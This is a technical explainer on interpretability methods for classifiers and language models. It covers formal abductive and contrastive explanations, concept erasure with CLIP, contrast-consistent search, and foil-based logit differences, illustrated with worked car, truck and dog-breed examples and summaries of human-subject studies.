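A feasible explainer has to give up success, coherence or irreducibility. Some earlier explainers give up success, so they leave some inputs unexplained. Others, like the ones that produced "high power" and "red", give up coherence. Amgoud and colleagues prefer to give up irreducibility. They argue against leaving anyone without an explanation, since some laws give people a right to one, and they argue that a superfluous feature is better than an error.

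They compared three ways to do this using a collection of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. Every animal in the collection that gives milk is a mammal and every one with feathers is a bird, so the irreducible explanations include "milk" for an antelope and "feathers" for a crow. No animal in the collection has both, but the researchers count this as a conflict because the two explanations don't disagree about any feature. (Under the definition in the constraints paper, it would be a conflict only if an animal with milk and feathers were possible.)

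The first method, the trivial explainer, returns the entire description of the antelope. Two different descriptions can't both fit the same animal, so the explanations never conflict, but we learn nothing from them.

The irrefutable explainer keeps an explanation only if it is incompatible with every valid explanation of other labels in the sample. Its explanation for the antelope still contained 14 of the 16 features, including that the animal has four legs and a tail and isn't venomous. Removing any one of the 14 would have made it compatible with a valid explanation of another label. For the truck and the bicycle above, this method would return "cargo bed, no handlebars" and "handlebars, no cargo bed", which are also complete descriptions.

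The surrogate explainer gives much shorter explanations. It builds a decision tree, a series of tests on the features, that agrees with the classifier on every animal in the sample, and then explains the tree instead of the classifier. Because a tree is simple enough to check over the whole input space, its explanations are guaranteed to be coherent. In the experiment, the tree tested for milk first, so "milk" was enough to explain the antelope's classification, while the crow's explanation became "feathers, no milk".

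However, the tree can disagree with the classifier on any input outside the sample. For the three vehicles, one tree might test for a cargo bed first and label a cargo bike "truck", while another might test for handlebars first and label it "bicycle". Both trees match the sample and give coherent explanations, but the classifier might agree with only one of them. The explainer avoids the conflict because it labels the cargo bike without querying the classifier.

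A larger sample can reveal such a mistake, but the explainer may then have to drop earlier explanations. If we add a cargo bike that the classifier labels "bicycle", "cargo bed" no longer explains "truck". Amgoud and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable too. An explainer that always returns at least one explanation, and whose explanations are feasible, irreducible and valid for the sample, can't also guarantee that it will keep them all as the sample grows.

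### Explanations made of concepts

Pixels would make poor explanations even with a perfect guarantee, so Canizales and colleagues apply the definitions to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". Their abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves a picture's label when all the others are erased. Their contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the label.

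To find and erase the concepts, they use CLIP, the model that places images and matching captions close together:

1. Compute a vector for each concept from captions such as "a photo of a harbour".
2. Translate the classifier's internal activations for a picture into CLIP's space.
3. Erase the chosen concepts by changing the picture's vector so that their strengths become zero.
4. Translate the result back and let the last part of the classifier label it.

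The experiments used three methods of erasing concepts and three search algorithms. The classifiers, a version of CLIP and the common networks ResNet18 and VGG19, sorted either photographs of animals and objects or satellite images into ten classes. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts. "Harbour" was enough to keep the label "ship" for some pictures, and "forest" was enough for "deer".

Individual pictures often had many explanations. For photographs that ResNet18 correctly labelled "car", one erasure method gave an average of 42.5 to 547.7 abductive explanations per picture, depending on the search algorithm. But many pictures shared the same few explanations. In each of the four groups of pictures in the main results, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every picture when using at least one of the erasure methods. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to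 more pictures than longer explanations did.

One of these groups contained trucks that ResNet18 had labelled as anything other than a truck, so the complement of "truck" defined what needed explaining. The group would include both a truck misclassified as a car and one misclassified as a ship, although the two errors might have quite different causes.

The results are useful for finding out what a classifier relies on, including things it shouldn't. For example, "smoke, rat, duck" was among the most widely shared explanations for pictures of seas and lakes that one model had labelled "forest". It is less clear whether the explanations still have the guarantees in their definitions.

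### What the guarantees mean when absence is an estimate

The first difficulty is that, with 300 concepts, there are too many ways of erasing the concepts outside an abductive explanation to check them all. Canizales and colleagues check only the case where all of those concepts are erased. This is enough if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the label from the original one to another.

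They tested this assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to abductive explanations and checking whether the label stayed the same. It stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the group of pictures, and in 72.2% for correctly labelled cars. The researchers conclude that the guarantee holds probabilistically for the great majority of cases close to the explanation. That seems generous for the lowest-scoring group, where the label changed in nearly half of the checks.

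Contrastive explanations are better justified because they need only one change that works. The researchers prove that their simplified definition identifies the right sets even without monotonicity, but the proof assumes that no smaller set would change the label. Two of their algorithms try to shrink a set by removing one concept at a time, which could miss a much smaller set. For example, if erasing three concepts changes the label but erasing any two of them doesn't, the algorithms stop with all three, even if erasing one of them alone would have worked.

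Joint coherence has a separate problem that would remain even if the classifier were monotonic. In the original definition, an abductive explanation covers every input with the same features, but in the concept-based version it covers only edited versions of one picture. "Harbour" could be enough for "ship" in one photograph and for "truck" in another, because erasing the listed concepts leaves other information in the activations. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it needs an input that both explanations cover.

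The researchers also pooled groups of pictures with different labels and found that each explanation then covered a smaller share of the pictures. They take this as a sign that each explanation is characteristic of its own group. But some of the decrease is just arithmetic. If an explanation covers all of one group, adding an equally large group halves its share unless it also covers some of the new pictures.

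The meaning of "erased" is also uncertain, because the researchers subtract the average of the dataset's image vectors before measuring concept strengths. A strength of zero for "wheels" therefore means that a picture has about as much of the concept as the average picture, not that it has no wheels. In a dataset with many cars and trucks, the average picture is presumably somewhat wheel-like. Strengths can also be negative, and erasing such a concept raises its strength to zero. One explanation of "ship" included a negative strength for "countryside", so erasing "countryside" made the picture more like countryside.

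The erasure is also partly lost in the translation back to the classifier. In one check, the researchers used pictures that showed wheels but no ears, and measured "wheels" with a separate concept vector in the classifier's own activations. Its strength fell from 0.92 to 0.79 after they erased "wheels". Erasing "ears" instead should have made no difference, but it lowered the strength of "wheels" to 0.84. Another way of translating back was much worse, because the measured strength of "wheels" rose to 10.6 after they erased it.

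The researchers take the drop to 0.79 as a sign that the erasure works, since they require only that the strength goes down. But if the label changes after such an edit, we can't conclude that the classifier needed the wheels, because most of the wheel concept's measured strength remains and the edit may have changed something else. Even the measurement depends on a negative set, because the concept vector came from comparing pictures with wheels to pictures without them. The formal guarantees are best understood as describing edited activations, and applying them to pictures without wheels requires further evidence.

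### Giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation

Another way to test whether "car" and "not a car" are compatible is to compare their probabilities. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and co-authors introduced in 2022, uses negation consistency to find what a language model represents as true. It looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite answers to pairs of contradictory statements, such as "this is a car" and "this is not a car", without needing labels for which statement is true.

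If a detector gives the two statements probabilities p and q, the search tries to minimise this quantity across all the pairs:

loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities sum to one. The second prevents the detector from giving every statement a probability of one half, which would be consistent but useless. The loss is zero only if one statement gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0.

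Farquhar and co-authors showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy this. Suppose a model reads descriptions of four photographs, each followed by "this is a car" or "this is not a car". One detector responds to whether the statement is true. Another ignores cars and responds to daylight. It accepts "this is a car" for every photograph taken by day and "this is not a car" for every photograph taken at night:

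| Photograph | Truth detector: "car" / "not a car" | Daylight detector: "car" / "not a car" |
|---|---|---|
| Car by day | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Car at night | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Dog by day | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Dog at night | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

Both detectors have a loss of zero. We could replace daylight with any other yes-or-no property of the photographs, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns of answers have a loss of zero. One of them is the truth detector with all its answers reversed.

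This argument proves only that such detectors can exist. A search limited to a single direction might never find them if the model's activations didn't represent the property in a suitable way. But when Farquhar and co-authors added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, the search often detected the added word instead of the answer.

Inconsistent probabilities can still reveal a fault. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that Qwen often rejected both a statement and its negation, which was a good reason to distrust its answers. But a model that gave one statement in each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0 would pass their test even if it were wrong every time.

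Consistency with a complement therefore doesn't determine what a concept means. It requires a detector to divide the pictures into two groups, but neither group has to be the cars. Labels help, because labelling the car at night as a car rules out the daylight detector and seven other patterns. But even if we labelled all four photographs, two detectors could match every label and still classify a pickup truck differently, one as a car and the other as "not a car", with each consistent with its own complement.

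## Contrastive explanations that name the alternative

If someone asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "car" rather than "truck", "truck" is the only foil, so the answer needs only the scores for those two classes. Nobody has to decide whether pickups, tractors or blank frames count as "not a car".

### Subtracting one logit from another

The usual method is to explain the difference between the two logits instead of the car logit alone. Suppose that the first photograph's logits come from two features, its wheels and its low roof, which contribute these amounts (bicycles are left out to keep the example short):

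| | Car | Truck | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | +2 | +2.5 | −1 |
| Low roof | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Logit | 3 | 2 | −1 |

If we explained only the car logit, the wheels would look like the main reason for the label. Subtracting the foil's column from the car column gives a different answer for each foil:

| | Car rather than truck | Car rather than dog |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | −0.5 | +3 |
| Low roof | +1.5 | +1 |
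| Difference between the logits | +1 | +4 |

When the alternative is "truck", the wheels count slightly against "car", and the low roof is the only reason for "car". When the alternative is "dog", the wheels provide three of the four points for "car".

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between their classes. "Car" is about 2.7 times as probable as "truck" (e to the power of 1) and about 55 times as probable as "dog" (e to the power of 4). Adding a hundred dog breeds as classes would lower the probability of "car", but it wouldn't change either ratio as long as the existing logits stayed the same. Naming a foil therefore avoids having to decide how to weight the other classes.

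Contrastive methods for images are fairly new. Abhishek and Kamath found very few when they wrote their review, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), in late 2020. They name Dhurandhar and colleagues' search for pertinent negatives as the first. A 2020 method by Prabhushankar and others was much faster because it added a contrast between two classes to existing gradient methods and needed only one backward pass through the network.

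### Explaining a language model's choice of word

Researchers soon applied the same idea to text. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, rely on the last step of most classifiers being linear. The network reduces the input to a list of numbers, h, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. Subtracting the foil's weights from the predicted class's weights gives a direction, u. Their method keeps the part of h that lies along u and discards the rest, because the rest adds the same amount to both logits.

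In the car example, let h be (1, 1), for wheels and a low roof. The weights are (2, 1) for "car" and (2.5, −0.5) for "truck", so u is (−0.5, 1.5). The part of h along u is (−0.2, 0.6). Recomputing the logits from this part gives 0.2 for "car" and −0.8 for "truck". The difference is still 1, although both logits are much lower.

Jacovi and colleagues tried this on a language model trained to sort short biographies into 27 professions. They added the probabilities of the predicted profession and the foil, then measured how far the predicted profession's share of that total fell when they masked names and pronouns. For biographies that the model had labelled "paralegal", the share fell by 10.5 percentage points when the foil was "attorney" and by 0.02 points when it was "composer". The model was apparently using gender to tell paralegals from attorneys, since 9% of the paralegals and 62% of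 the attorneys in this collection were men.

A foil whose logit is far below the predicted class's will get a low score even if the model relies on gender just as much, so the tiny figure for "composer" doesn't show that gender is irrelevant to that contrast. Suppose masking the names lowers the difference between the two logits by 1. If the difference was initially 1, the predicted class's share falls from 73% to 50%. If it was 8, the share only falls from 99.97% to 99.91%.

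Language models that generate text have far more alternatives. GPT-2, an early one, picks each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary explanation highlights "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but not "crying" or "walking". An explanation of why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and if the alternative is "walking", it highlights "stop".

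They also tested the method on pairs of sentences in which changing one word makes the grammar wrong, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A good explanation of why the model predicts "themselves" rather than "herself" should highlight "teenagers". For GPT-2 and a similar model, contrastive explanations matched the relevant words better overall than ordinary ones, which didn't always do better than random scores.

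In another experiment, Yin and Neubig used the 10,000 most common vocabulary items as foils and grouped the foils that had similar explanations. When the model's word was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was "man", one group contained words for fruit, ships, glass and other things that aren't people. The alternatives to "man" don't form a single category, but some of them may belong together because the same evidence rules them out. Some groups are harder to interpret, such as one for "his" that includes "you", "not", "what" and an opening bracket.

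### Shared, one-sided and directly contrastive evidence

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) describes a method for images that applies the subtraction to concepts extracted by a program. For each class, the program breaks the network's activations into ten recurring patterns and treats each pattern as a concept. The method then raises the concepts gradually from zero to their strengths in a particular picture and adds up how much each one changes the difference between the two logits.

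Each concept's score has two parts, which are how much it raises the predicted class's logit and how much it lowers the foil's. Visser and colleagues use these parts to describe a concept's effect as shared, one-sided or directly contrastive. The car example contains all three:

| Feature and foil | Raises "car" by | Lowers the foil by | Total | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels, truck | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | shared |
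| Low roof, truck | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | directly contrastive |
| Wheels, dog | 2 | 1 | 3 | directly contrastive |
| Low roof, dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | one-sided |

The researchers tested the method on an ImageNet classifier that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One of the ten beagle concepts favoured "foxhound", which the ordinary importance scores for "beagle" couldn't show. Several others raised both logits, so their effects on the difference largely cancelled out. More of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle" when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. This may help explain why the network has more trouble telling beagles from foxhounds.

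To check the scores, Visser and colleagues removed two highly ranked concepts at a time for 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the logits more than removing random concepts did. The scores outperformed the ordinary ranking most clearly for concepts that favour the foil, as we might expect, since the ordinary ranking doesn't depend on which of the two classes a concept favours.

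A further experiment compared narrow contrasts with broad ones, such as "dog" against every class that isn't a dog. Removing the top two concepts for "beagle rather than foxhound" also considerably affected the contrast between dogs and everything else. So even the concepts that matter most for telling these breeds apart are partly evidence of a dog in general. The effect was more specific to the pair when the alternative class was less similar to a beagle.

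Visser and colleagues warn against taking the exact size of the scores too seriously, because ten patterns reproduce the activations only roughly. Like standard attribution methods, their method can't identify a missing cargo bed as a reason for "car rather than truck", because it starts from zero and a concept with a strength of zero always gets a score of zero. Starting from the concepts of an average truck would solve this, but only if the list of concepts included cargo beds, which a list extracted from pictures of cars probably wouldn't.

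### Finding what separates two dog breeds

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, look for the difference between two classes inside the network instead of subtracting logits. For each class, they take up to 60 pictures that the network assigns to it and keep the activations that contributed most to that label. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, much like training a concept vector with the foil's pictures as the negative set. Finally, they extract six patterns from the activations on the predicted class's side and illustrate them with small crops from real photographs.

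One of their examples is the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky. The separate explanations for the two breeds looked almost the same, consisting mostly of noses, eyes and ears. When the researchers stitched the six crops from the malamute explanation into one image and gave it to the network, it assigned "malamute" a probability of only 0.14 and "Eskimo dog" 0.37. When they instead used the crops from the contrast with huskies, the probability of "malamute" rose to 0.50.

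The new crops included grass, a dog's feet on grass, and what looked like the tops of human heads, none of which makes a dog a malamute. To test the effect of people, the researchers pasted a person into 60 pictures that the network had labelled "husky":

| | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black shape instead | 0.342 | 0.189 |

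The black shape had little effect, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the change. But the researchers used the same cutout of a person every time, and it came from a photograph that the network had labelled "malamute". A test with many different people would be better evidence of a general bias.

They also checked whether moving a picture's activations towards another class would change its label to that class. A thousand classes give almost a million ordered pairs, so they tried ten random targets for each class and repeated this five times. The label changed as intended for 79.5% of the pairs in a network trained to resist manipulated images, but for only 34.3% in an ordinary version of the same network. The failures may occur because moving away from one class can lead to a third class instead of the intended one.

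In a medical example, the researchers compared basal cell carcinoma with trichoblastoma, a very similar-looking skin tumour. The contrast for carcinoma highlighted white gaps inside the tumour and the outer layer of the skin. Both make medical sense, since a carcinoma often has white areas around it and is sometimes attached to the outer skin, which a trichoblastoma never is. When the researchers masked the 20% of pixels that gave the strongest evidence for "trichoblastoma", the average maximum score for "carcinoma" rose from 0.013 to 0.408. But masking the evidence for carcinoma in pictures of carcinomas lowered both scores, so removing evidence for one class doesn't necessarily add evidence for the other.

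### Comparing a teapot with the most similar vase

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) uses a particular picture as the foil when explaining a network that distinguishes teapots from vases. For each teapot, the method finds the vase that produces the most similar activations in the network, provided that the network classified both correctly. It lists the concepts relevant to each picture and removes those on both lists. The explanation consists of the concepts left on each list.

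This resembles comparing a car with a truck on the same street. The explanations are long, whereas a person might just say that the teapot has a spout. The researchers divided the concepts into four bands by relevance, and the typical explanation had 17 in the strongest band, 40 and 78 in the next two, and 100 in the weakest.

The researchers conclude that highly relevant concepts lead to shorter explanations. This follows largely from how they defined the bands, each of which contains a quarter of the total relevance. Filling a band takes five concepts if each has 5% of the total, but fifty if each has 0.5%.

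They also tested whether the explanations stayed the same length when they altered the pictures. Turning a picture upside down significantly changed the length only in the weakest band, while rotating it just 10 degrees changed the length in the other three. According to the paper's results, visual noise shortened the explanations in every band, but according to its discussion, noise lengthened them. They did not check whether the altered pictures still got the same concepts, which matters more than the number of concepts.

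### Choosing the foil

The most similar picture is a sensible foil if nobody has asked about a particular alternative. Another common choice is the class with the second-highest logit, which for the first photograph is "truck". When a model makes a mistake, the correct label is often more useful, and Jacovi and colleagues use it to look for the words that caused the mistake.

The person who asked may have had a different alternative in mind. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) defines the foil as the action the user expected but the system didn't perform. It describes identifying the foil as the main challenge, because expectations vary with the person and the situation.

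Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, also object to using the model's second choice as the foil, because two classes can be close for a model without being easy for people to confuse. They instead train a second model to predict what an average person would answer, and use that answer as the foil. They avoid asking people for their own answer first because earlier studies found that people tend to dislike getting an AI's advice after they have already decided.

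### Experiments with people

Buçinca and colleagues tested their approach online with 628 people, whose task was to recommend exercises. They assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

- no help from an AI
- an AI recommendation with an ordinary explanation listing everything in its favour
- a recommendation contrasted with the predicted human answer
- a recommendation contrasted with a random answer
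- a recommendation contrasted with the participant's own first answer

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer improved significantly more at the task than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People who saw the recommendation contrasted with their own first answer did about as well in accuracy and learning, but felt less competent and less independent. People also learned more with the predicted foil than with the random one, but this difference was only marginally significant. The study therefore supports contrastive explanations more clearly than any particular way of choosing the foil, and it measured only short-term learning.

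Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students made 4,000 guesses in total, with these results:

| | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a gradient method | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Accuracy with a method that erases words | 63.1% | 64.6% |

Without any explanation, participants were right 61.4% of the time. The researchers report that contrastive explanations were significantly better than non-contrastive ones, but a gain of about 1.5 percentage points is small, especially since the foil was always the other word on the screen and in real use the explainer would often have to guess it. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, accuracy with either contrastive method was only 52.25%, barely better than chance.

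Contrastive explanations don't always help. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) studied programs that learn by trial and error which actions to take. Participants often preferred complete explanations of a program's behaviour, and these were never worse than contrastive ones, at least when they were reasonably short. This seems plausible, because someone who can easily read the whole explanation gains little from one that leaves part of it out.

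Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, questioned the assumption that people naturally explain things by contrast. They asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that showed why the person was, for example, a surgeon. Others marked the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a member of another medical profession. Three people annotated each biography for each task.

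People marked about four words instead of eight when asked the contrastive question. But answers to the two versions of the question agreed about as well as different people's answers to the same version. Computer-generated explanations also matched the human ones about equally well, whether or not either was contrastive. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively. The drop from eight words to four still suggests that naming a foil made a difference. In one surgeon's biography, people marked "medical degree" only when the question named no foil, presumably because other medical professionals have one too.

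### What cancels out

Leaving out the medical degree is reasonable if everyone already knows the person works in medicine, but otherwise the explanation omits something important. Similarly, "It has a low roof" may explain why a photograph shows a car rather than a truck, but not why it shows a vehicle at all.

In the car example, the logit for "car" was 0.2 after the projection discarded everything that favoured "car" and "truck" equally. The weights for "dog" are (−1, 0), so its logit was also 0.2. The remaining information was exactly enough to distinguish the car from a truck, but it didn't favour "car" over "dog".

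Jacovi and colleagues found a similar effect in the biographies. They kept only the information that separated the predicted profession from a foil, then measured how much the probabilities of all the professions changed. For "paralegal", the change was greatest when the foil was "attorney" (4.68 on their scale) and smallest when it was "surgeon" (0.78). The contrast leaves out more of the model's usual evidence when the foil is more similar to the predicted profession.

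One reply is that leaving out shared evidence suits the question, since someone who asks "Why a car rather than a truck?" already accepts that it's a vehicle. Anyone who doubts that can ask "Why a car rather than a dog?" instead. We can also report the shared evidence separately, as Visser and colleagues do by showing a concept's effect on each logit. The table would then show that wheels add 2 points to "car" and 2.5 to "truck", instead of only the difference of −0.5.

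### The other 998 classes

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an explanation of one label against one foil leaves 998 classes unmentioned. If "car" has a higher logit than the runner-up, it also has a higher logit than every other class, but the reasons may differ from class to class. For example, the low roof explains why "car" scored higher than "truck", while the wheels are the main reason it scored higher than "dog".

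Most of the 998 classes are so unlikely that nobody would ask about them, and people can ask about a second foil if the first answer doesn't satisfy them. A program could also group classes that the same evidence rules out, as Yin and Neubig did with words, and explain one foil from each group. Or it could rule out the classes in stages, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest a version for several foils, which would keep all the information that distinguishes the predicted class from any of them. In the car example, this would keep everything, because the comparison with "truck" gives the direction (−0.5, 1.5), the comparison with "dog" gives (3, 1), and together these cover both features. With more features, the method would still discard evidence that favours every class equally, such as daylight in the earlier example. But the explanation would no longer be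 short, and brevity was a large part of the reason for naming a foil.

### Foils that make a model look good

People can also choose a foil that hides a model's faults. Someone who wanted the biography classifier to look unbiased could explain its "paralegal" labels with "composer" as the foil, and names and pronouns would seem almost irrelevant. A contrast between a malamute and a teapot would probably highlight the dog's face and fur and leave out the grass.

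Always using the runner-up would prevent people from choosing a foil after seeing the results. A more thorough check is to compute the explanation for every foil and report those for which a suspicious feature matters most. When Jacovi and colleagues did this with names and pronouns, "attorney" ranked first among the foils for "paralegal". This check works only if someone already suspects the feature. The researchers found the grass in the malamute pictures by choosing a similar breed as the foil and looking at whatever the method returned.

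### A foil that is not on the list

Sometimes the classifier has no label for the foil. If someone asks why the example classifier called a photograph a car rather than a van, there is no van logit to subtract. This is less of a problem for language models, whose vocabularies include most single words people might ask about.

We could collect photographs of vans and train a linear detector to separate their activations from those of cars. Or we could compare the picture of the car with one of a similar-looking van. Either method might reveal, for example, that the network responds differently to sliding doors. But if the classifier also labels the van "car", there is no difference in labels to explain. The accurate answer to "Why a car rather than a van?" is then that the classifier couldn't have output "van".

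Using the nearest available class instead can be misleading. For a photograph of a tractor, the classifier might return "truck", with "car" as the runner-up. Subtracting the logits would explain why "truck" scored higher than "car", but the result would not show that both labels were wrong.
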